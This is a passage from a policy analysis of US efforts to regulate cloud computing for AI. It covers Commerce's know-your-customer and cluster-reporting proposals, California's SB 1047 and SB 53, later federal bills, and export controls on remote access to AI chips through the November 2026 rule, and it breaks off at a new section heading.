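Commerce appears to have issued no final rule by October 2026. Without one, the proposal does not require American providers to verify foreign customers' identities or report those customers' training runs.

President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 explains only part of this. It cancelled the instructions to cover foreign resellers and require AI reports, but it may not have removed the power to do so, because the proposal's formal statement of authority cites IEEPA and Order 13984, not Order 14110. The original instruction to verify foreign customers also remained in place because it came from Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021, so Commerce could have dropped the AI provisions and finished the rest.

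The timing doesn't show whether industry opposition accounts for the rest. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, less than nine months before the change of government. Commerce had taken 28 months to get from its first request for comments to a proposal, so it could easily have run out of time even if nobody had objected. After January 2025, new officials with other priorities were in charge. They may have shelved the rule because of the objections, because they disliked regulation in general, or because they preferred other tools. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence of the officials' own reasons.

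The influence of the 2021 comments is better documented. Commerce wrote that feedback had led it to drop national identification numbers from the rule, and it adopted the commenters' position on foreign subsidiaries. Both changes narrowed the rule long before any decision on whether to abandon it.

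## Reports by owners of large computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 also told the Commerce Department to collect reports from American companies about their own training runs and computing clusters, which are sets of machines on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. An owner can describe a cluster without looking at any customer's work, so these reports raise fewer privacy problems than identity checks do. In 2024 BIS and the California legislature each tried to place duties on operators of very large clusters. BIS mainly wanted facts about hardware and models, while California wanted operators to know their biggest customers.

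### The September 2024 proposal

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment would increasingly build large AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could train such models and how reliable and secure the models were. BIS had sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024, and the rule would have turned it into regular reporting.

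Two activities triggered a report:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second.

BIS raised the network speed threshold from the executive order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). This narrowed the rule before anyone had commented on it, because clusters with slower links no longer counted.

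A company would email BIS every quarter with its reportable plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters.

The executive order required owners to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. But most of the questions BIS listed were about models: training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of "red-team" tests for dangerous behaviour. A cloud provider that trained no models would have had little to report. BIS might have been able to use a catch-all item on activities that raise national-security concerns to ask about customers.

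The duty to report a training run fell on whoever conducted it. A cloud provider would report its cluster, and an American customer would report its own run. A foreign company renting the same chips from abroad would not have to report. BIS's January proposal would have covered some of those runs by making the provider report them. Without that proposal, no one would have had to report them under this one.

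### How large a reportable cluster was

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier billing example, it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The two thresholds therefore covered different companies. The 20,000 chips in the billing example could also reach 10^26 operations, but they amount to only a fifth of a reportable cluster. A neocloud could have hosted that run without having to report to BIS. BIS would have received a report only from the developer and could not have checked it against one from the cluster's owner.

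BIS also did not say in the proposal how precise the operations had to be, though it excluded "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros. In 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold, so a cluster of 60,000 would be reportable by that measure but not in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What the trade associations asked for

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, accepted the aim of the rule in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). SIIA, which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, also accepted it in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Neither association challenged BIS's use of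 the Defense Production Act or asked it to exempt cluster owners.

CCIA and SIIA both divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours per company, which they called far too low. They wanted reports every six or twelve months, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports only.

BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year may well have been low, since it allows only about 83 hours a quarter for detailed questions on security and testing. But even ten times as many hours would have cost little compared with the computing itself. At an assumed $100 an hour, 3,330 hours would cost $333,000, while renting 100,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.75 billion, roughly 5,000 times as much. SIIA's concern about start-ups is also hard to justify with thresholds this high, although a well-funded young AI company could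 have crossed them.

The frequency of filing mattered more to BIS than to the companies. With filings every six months, each covering plans for the next six months, BIS would still have had continuous notice unless plans changed. Annual filings with the same six-month horizon would have left half of each year without advance notice, and a 29-day run could have started and finished in that half. CCIA's half-yearly schedule was therefore a workable compromise, but the Chamber's annual one would have worked only if BIS also extended the planning horizon.

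The associations had a better case on confidentiality, since a list of the country's largest AI clusters with details of their defences would be valuable to a spy. BIS promised to treat reports as business secrets under the Defense Production Act, but planned to receive them by email. SIIA pointed out that a company might email an encrypted file and then send the password to the same inbox, where an intruder could find both. It suggested a secure portal like the federal cybersecurity agency's. Both associations also asked BIS to confirm that the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, would not apply. These requests would have been easy for BIS to meet.

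CCIA also found a gap in the rule's drafting. BIS had explained that a company with no changes since its last report could say so. But the text of the rule allowed a short confirmation only when a company had no reportable activity, so it was unclear what an owner had to file for a cluster that kept running unchanged. CCIA asked for a short confirmation in that case too. Both associations urged BIS to count compute by the method of the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers. A common method would have made the calculations easier, but it would also have let the regulated companies help define what was reportable.

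Other groups disagreed about the scope of reporting. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for adjusted reporting on open-source models. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, called for more reporting and a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. A registry could reveal undeclared clusters, which BIS's proposal had no obvious way of doing.

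BIS appears never to have finalised the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists it only as a proposal. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, about 100 days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the rule. The associations had asked for changes, not withdrawal, so the revocation explains the outcome better than their comments do.

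On 19 December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have required owners of data centres above 10^20 operations per second to report the location and owner of each one. It would also have required infrastructure-as-a-service providers to carry out know-your-customer checks on foreign customers, and it included fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

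### California's cluster section

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was mainly about AI developers. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. One section placed duties on cluster operators. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defined a cluster with the same figures as the executive order, 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations per second.

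The section applied when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator then had to:

1. obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. check the information again and repeat the assessment if the customer came back for a similar amount of compute;
4. keep records, including the internet addresses the customer used, and give the state attorney general records of its compliance on request;
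5. be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Operators would have checked only customers with very large orders, whatever their nationality. The difficulty of telling foreigners from Americans and the cost of each check, both weaknesses of the federal KYC proposal, would therefore have mattered little. The section resembled the kind of duty that Microsoft's president had endorsed in 2023.

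Intent was harder to assess. An operator can ask a customer what it plans to do and compare the answer with the size and duration of the order. The section required operators to have written policies for this assessment, but billing records cannot establish intent, so an operator that followed its policies could still be wrong.

The shutdown duty required operators to be able to stop a customer's run, and cloud providers can already close an account. Using that power would be harder, because an operator that stopped a lawful run by mistake could waste millions of dollars' worth of the customer's computing time. Operators would therefore want a safe harbour before acting on suspicion.

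The definition of a cluster also limited which operators the section covered. An operator whose largest cluster had 60,000 H100s would fall below the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it could host a covered training run without having any of these duties.

### Who objected, and what changed

The best-documented objection to the cluster section itself came from a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wrote in March 2024 that it was concerned about the privacy effects of making operators collect customers' details (EFF, 2024). The concern had less force here than it would for ordinary hosting, because people do not rent $100 million of computing for private use. The final text also let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's. But the required records of the internet addresses behind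 each access could still have revealed which engineers worked on a project, and when.

Google, Meta and OpenAI publicly criticised SB 1047 as a whole, chiefly for its demands on developers. Google both develops AI and rents out compute, so its criticism of the bill doesn't show what it thought of the cluster section.

Amendments kept the section but changed its wording. The April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have had operators assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. A later text changed the word to "train". Deploying a model means making it available to users, which may take far less computing than training it. The new wording matched the section's trigger, which already depended on having enough compute for training. Operators can also at least partly infer from an order whether a customer intends to train a model. Over the same months,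 the legislature dropped plans for a new state agency and softened several of the duties on developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He gave no separate reason for rejecting the cluster section. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

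### Why SB 53 left cluster operators out

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describes it as a law on "large developers". Developers above the training threshold must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law imposes no KYC, record-keeping or shutdown duties on cluster operators.

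Opposition from cloud providers could have contributed to the section being dropped, but the evidence for this is weak. The section survived the summer of 2024, when Wiener was accepting amendments to satisfy industry, and that was the obvious time for cloud companies to get it removed if they had made this a priority. SB 53 also dropped some of SB 1047's most contested duties on developers, such as the duty to be able to shut a model down. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency from developers. A legislator who wanted Newsom's signature had good reason to build on that report and leave out everything else, whatever the cloud companies thought.

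Another explanation is that developers know about the safety tests, risk plans and incidents that SB 53 covers, while cloud providers normally know about none of them. A developer also knows its total compute use across several providers, which no single provider can see.

That does not explain why the legislature gave up the operator as a second source of information. A developer that hides a training run will leave it out of its reports, but the cluster operator would hold an invoice for tens of millions of chip-hours, which an authority could compare with the developer's account. SB 1047 would have required operators to keep such records. SB 53 instead relies on developers to declare themselves, with whistleblower protection as the main check. The lack of operator records would matter less if only a handful of well-known companies could afford such a run, because the authority would already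 know whom to ask.

### Laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

Most later measures also regulate developers.

| Measure | Who bears the main duties | Duty on compute operators to report training runs or customers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | None |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, apparently | None apparent |
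| EU AI Act (2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025) | Companies that place models on the market | None |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Large frontier developers | None in its definitions or its main rules on developers' safety frameworks |
| S. 5054 (2026 bill) | Owners of data centres of 25 megawatts or more | None; the reports cover energy, water and land use |

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "providers", meaning companies that place a model on the market. A provider must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and must document the compute it used. A cloud company must make these reports only for its own models. In the United States, three state statutes also bind frontier developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups them as "frontier developer laws".

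The main federal bill takes the same approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill's 22 definitions include no cloud provider, computing cluster or data centre, which suggests that the sponsors did not mean to regulate them. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun to. A "large" one also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they follow it.

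The spending test is meant to spare smaller companies, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It also excludes a neocloud that rents out 100,000 chips but trains no models itself. The test would cover Google as a developer but not CoreWeave, which only rents out computing power. An auditor could still ask a developer for its cloud invoices, and so use the provider's records without placing a duty on the provider.

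Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, from the same month, comes closest to reviving reports by cluster owners. It would require data centres with at least 25 megawatts of power demand to report their electricity, water and backup power every year, whether or not they were used for AI, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Federal agencies would publish the reports, and the bill would void contract terms that required secrecy. In *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026), Warner's office presents the bill as a response to the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, not as a way to find out who is training AI.

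The reports would still reveal something about compute. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 25 megawatts would power about 18,000 of them. The bill would therefore cover much smaller sites than BIS's proposal did, and its reports would be public. But electricity use doesn't show whose chips are running or whether they are training a model, and a 25-megawatt site may hold no AI chips.

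Warner's other bill, S. 5061, would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release. It defines such models by what they can do rather than how much compute went into them, so cloud providers' records would be of little use in enforcing it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives would go much further than a reporting duty by halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

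### What AI companies supported in 2026

By 2026, according to King & Spalding, leading AI companies had proposed a self-regulatory body to oversee safety standards for frontier development. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Companies that support such standards may still oppose compute reporting, because a company can accept audits of its models but object to telling a government who rents its chips.

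Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The bill, a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, proposed federal rules for developers and preceded the FRONTIER Act.

Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a commercial reason to prefer rules for AI developers to compute reporting. They would have to follow developer rules for their own frontier models anyway. A duty to report compute would add a second set of obligations and require them to report on customers, some of whom compete with them in AI. The FINRA model could in principle include such a duty, since FINRA requires brokers to report many bond trades in detail.

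## Export controls on remote access to AI chips

Most AI laws and bills after 2024 did not target cloud providers, but several export control measures did. The United States has required licences to ship advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. That requirement did not generally stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Virginia. Members of Congress call this a loophole, and some providers earn money from these rentals.

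### Why renting a chip has not counted as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer in Shanghai who rents a server in Malaysia receives none of these, because the chip stays in Malaysia and only the customer's own data and results cross the border. BIS took this view of cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also said that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, so long as the customer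 could not download it or obtain its code.

This reading suits controls meant to keep a machine out of foreign hands, since a cloud customer cannot take a rented chip apart, resell it or install it in a missile. It suits AI chips less well, because their value lies in the computing they do. A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the finished model to China.

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) points out that cloud companies have built their compliance work on this reading for nearly twenty years. Those that served Chinese customers on this basis were following official advice. But the advice had limits. BIS said in 2026 that an older rule already required a licence to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, for example to a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing.

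The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that China's access to advanced AI compute would rise by about 60% if reports are right that it could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting out that many chips around the clock would bring in about $11.7 billion a year. This is under 2% of worldwide cloud infrastructure spending at its 2026 rate, and some of the money would go to providers outside the United States. The revenue could still matter a great deal to a provider with large data centres in South-East Asia.

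### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's controls, so that BIS could regulate "remote access" as well as exports. The bill would not itself ban any rental, but it would let BIS require licences and impose penalties. Although it contains no know-your-customer (KYC) duty, providers would then have to find out who their customers were, because the restriction depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

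Representative Mike Lawler sponsored the House bill, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Senators McCormick and Cotton, both Republicans, and Wyden and Coons, both Democrats, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025.

The Senate text limits the new power in several ways:

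- The service must be infrastructure as a service.
- The user must be the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, a company based there or with its ultimate parent there, or a person under one of those governments' jurisdiction.
- The user must be outside the United States and somewhere other than where the chip is.
- The Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.
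- The power expires after ten years.

The examples of serious risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, and surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights. They do not include ordinary commercial training, but the list is only illustrative. Read literally, "has demonstrated" requires evidence that the risk has already appeared, which could delay controls on new kinds of misuse.

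According to IAPS, the House definition of remote access is broader than the Senate's and appears to also cover finished software. Under the House text, BIS could claim clear authority over remote use of AI models, but the Senate text would not give it that authority. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The letter left it unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as exporting it.

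The Senate text also excludes managed platforms, where the provider supplies the training software as well as the chips. IAPS, which supports the bill, considers the text too narrow because a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform instead of a bare server. The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of privacy or feasibility, since a provider that runs the training software usually knows more about the job than one that only supplies the machines.

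Industry often asks for narrower scope, but that doesn't show it obtained the change here. IAPS itself warns that a broad definition could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software, and senators could have had the same concern. The bill also has provisions that providers would welcome. Commerce would have to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, and hold a public roundtable with industry while preparing a report on privacy, compliance costs and licensing delays.

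### Four failed attempts and more than 100 lobbyists

The Associated Press investigation *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (29 October 2025) reported that lawmakers had tried four times since September 2024 to close the cloud loophole and failed each time, most recently in September 2025. According to disclosure reports, more than 100 lobbyists from technology companies and trade associations had tried "to weigh in".

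Those reports don't show how many lobbyists opposed the bill. Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose each quarter their client, the bills or issues they discussed and the total they received or spent, but not which side they took or how much of the money went on a particular bill. The same kind of entry could come from a lobbyist who wanted the bill to fail, one who wanted a clearer definition or one who supported it. The investigation's spending total, hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades, can't be attributed to key China-related bills alone, because it covers lobbyists who listed them "among other issues".

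Still, much of this lobbying was probably hostile. Technology companies told AP that further restrictions would push China to develop its own supply, and Nvidia said that bans on American computing only helped foreign competitors. Senator Wyden, a sponsor of the Senate bill, blamed the companies' money for the lack of progress. But Nvidia sells chips and does not speak for cloud providers. AWS did not respond on the record to questions about the loophole, and Microsoft's statement addressed its relationship with the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision instead.

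AP's evidence shows Chinese demand for American cloud services, but it shows little about how often Chinese developers trained models on them. Procurement documents showed that SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company, sought data analytics from AWS and Microsoft, and that a government-backed research institute sought $280,000 worth of OpenAI services through Microsoft. The documents don't show that either customer received the services, and neither customer asked for the thousands of AI chips needed to train a large model.

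Lobbying may have helped defeat the four attempts, but Congress fails to pass most bills, and in 2025 the administration was negotiating trade with Beijing. AP published its article the day before Presidents Trump and Xi met. Less than three months later, only 22 members of the House voted against the bill, so if companies campaigned against it there, they persuaded very few members. A bill can still stall in the Senate without a recorded vote, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who stopped it.

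### The campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule

Cloud companies spoke more openly about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. The rule imposed worldwide licensing requirements on advanced AI chips, with compliance due from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and the rest, which made up most of the world, faced limits on quantity.

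A large provider could avoid most individual licences by becoming a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. In return it had to meet security standards, screen its customers, report regularly to BIS and limit where it placed its chips. An American operator with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group, such as Malaysia.

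Oracle led the public opposition to the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, wrote in January 2025 that it would be one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would send business to Chinese competitors. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include the largest cloud companies, urged the administration not to rush the rule out. Google later told the White House that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

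Microsoft, by contrast, was prepared to accept security checks and reporting as a condition of selling abroad, but opposed a ceiling on what it could sell. When the rule appeared, Brad Smith said the company could comply fully with the rule's security standards. In February 2025 he asked the new administration to keep those standards but remove the quantity limits for the middle group of countries. Oracle had more to lose from the ceiling relative to its size. In 2024 it had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, one of the countries in the middle group.

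Glueck's warning about Chinese competitors was plausible in the long run but doubtful for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them inside China. Customers in Malaysia or Brazil could not have replaced many of Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. But they might have signed long contracts with Chinese companies for later years, and a permanent ceiling would have given them a reason to.

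*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries in the middle group. The first was the industry's own argument, while the second also came from foreign governments. President Trump was visiting Gulf states that week to announce AI deals that the rule would have complicated. The administration already wanted what the companies were campaigning for, so it is impossible to say how much their campaign influenced the decision.

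BIS did not formally repeal the text for another 18 months. In the meantime, companies had to work out which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming a 2023 requirement to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the incomplete rollback. The formal repeal in November 2026 also abolished validated end-user status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This ended a reporting arrangement that Microsoft had been willing to accept.

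### Why Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act

Later in 2025 some of the same companies supported an export restriction. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the act and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it supported it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia opposed the act and, with White House backing, led the lobbying that got it removed from the annual defence bill. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

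As customers competing for scarce chips, Amazon and Microsoft would have gained priority over Chinese buyers under the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia bore the costs. Their support for the bill shows that cloud providers sometimes support regulation of AI chips. It does not show that they object only to rules that cost them money, because the bill imposed no obligations on them, and a company opposed in principle to reporting on its customers could also have supported it.

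Microsoft's position on the Diffusion Rule is the better test because the rule's security and reporting conditions imposed costs on the company. But meeting those conditions would also have given Microsoft easier access to foreign markets than smaller rivals had. A clearer test would be a duty that cost a provider money and brought it no advantage, such as an obligation to report Chinese customers.

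### Two lighter designs

Two measures from 2026 required much less of American cloud providers. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, loosened export controls. It allowed companies to apply for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and the bureau would judge each application on its merits.

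To get a licence, the applicant had to list certain remote users of the chips and confirm that no banned user would have access to them, even after the sale. The Chinese recipient had to check its own customers, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that this requirement covered cloud providers renting out the chips. Nvidia had a reason to accept these know-your-customer conditions because it could not sell the chips to China without a licence. The conditions placed no burden on American cloud providers unless they operated the chips in China.

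This design is hard to enforce. BIS has limited ability to check how carefully a Chinese data centre screens its tenants, and the Chinese government may not want the data centre to cooperate. There may also be little experience to learn from, because Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the second measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". The Stored Communications Act limits such disclosures, as BSA argued in 2024.

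The bill would therefore remove a good reason for not reporting, but it would not require providers to report. A provider that discovered a Chinese military laboratory behind a shell company could tell Commerce. But a provider that never checked would have nothing to report and would face no penalty under the bill. One that earned millions from a suspicious customer would still have a reason not to look closely. The bill would work best for providers that already investigate abuse and would probably change little at the others.

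### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will rent a large amount of computing to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on applications case by case.

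The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. This is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed in the earlier billing example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The low limit can still be justified, because 750 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training V3, which it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with roughly the same computing speed as the H100.

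The licence requirement also applies to chips that are already installed. If a Malaysian company that owns 5,000 H100s starts renting 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia, even though no chip moves. The company must therefore get a licence first. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The requirement does not cover computing used only for systems that recommend products or content to users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

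BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The chip seller therefore has to make sure that the cloud provider carries out these know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

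Two objections to the 2024 KYC proposal are weaker here. Renting 750 chips for a year would cost about $13 million, so even a $4,500 review would add only 0.03% to the bill. Chinese customers also cannot avoid the rule by switching to a provider from another country if that provider uses chips under American control. They would have to find Chinese-made chips, or rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. Splitting the work would slow the training of a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but would matter much less for running a finished model. The rule therefore probably restricts training more effectively than use.

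Indirect access is a harder problem. WilmerHale reads the rule as covering a data centre that serves a permitted customer, such as a firm in Singapore, if that customer trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese company. The provider can ask its customer about this but usually cannot check the answer. Providers could object that they cannot know their customers' customers, and they would be largely right. BIS could address this objection by stating which questions a provider must ask and protecting providers that ask them.

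The rule also treats companies differently by nationality. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can. The limit on Chinese tenants still applies to American operators, so they could also lose business.

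### Whether BIS has the power

BIS may have exceeded its authority. It had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud services. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. BIS has tried to avoid this problem by regulating how the chips are used rather than the cloud service itself. A court might accept that reasoning more readily for a new shipment than for a chip that has been in the same building for two years.

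The Export Control Reform Act would make it harder for a provider to sue, because it exempts the decisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules. A provider could still argue that BIS had acted outside its powers. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

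The Senate's bill would settle part of the legal question, but its scope differs from that of the rule.

| | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Infrastructure as a service only | Computing power from a data centre, except for recommendation systems |
| Customers | Governments, companies and people of four countries | Companies from China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo |
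| Minimum size | None in the text | About 750 H100 chips |
| Chips inside the United States | Covered if the user is abroad | Apparently not covered, since no one exports them |
| Legal basis | Would give BIS new authority | Relies on BIS's existing authority |

Under the measure in the fourth row, a Chinese company now needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia but could apparently still rent them in Virginia without one. The unfinished 2024 KYC proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

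### The defence bill

Congress often attaches smaller measures to the annual defence authorisation bill because it passes every year. In July 2026 Senator Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. By early December it also contained provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely accessing advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator McCormick, the lead sponsor of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, backed those provisions.

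According to Eastland's sources, the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had by then agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill. They had not yet released the text, so it was unclear how much of the Remote Access Security Act it contained. The Act had not become law on its own.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal at Nvidia that month and links it to a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the defence bill. If the account is accurate, the scandal came too late to explain the House vote in January or the Senate's decision in July, but it may explain why opposition that had succeeded in 2025 was less effective a year later.

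Another bill in the same package, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. An industry group that included Nvidia had said such tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But shortly before the final text was due, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to install its own software, which can track where chips are for government audits. A chip's location does not reveal who is renting it, so providers would still have to check their customers themselves.

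## Energy and water reporting by data centres

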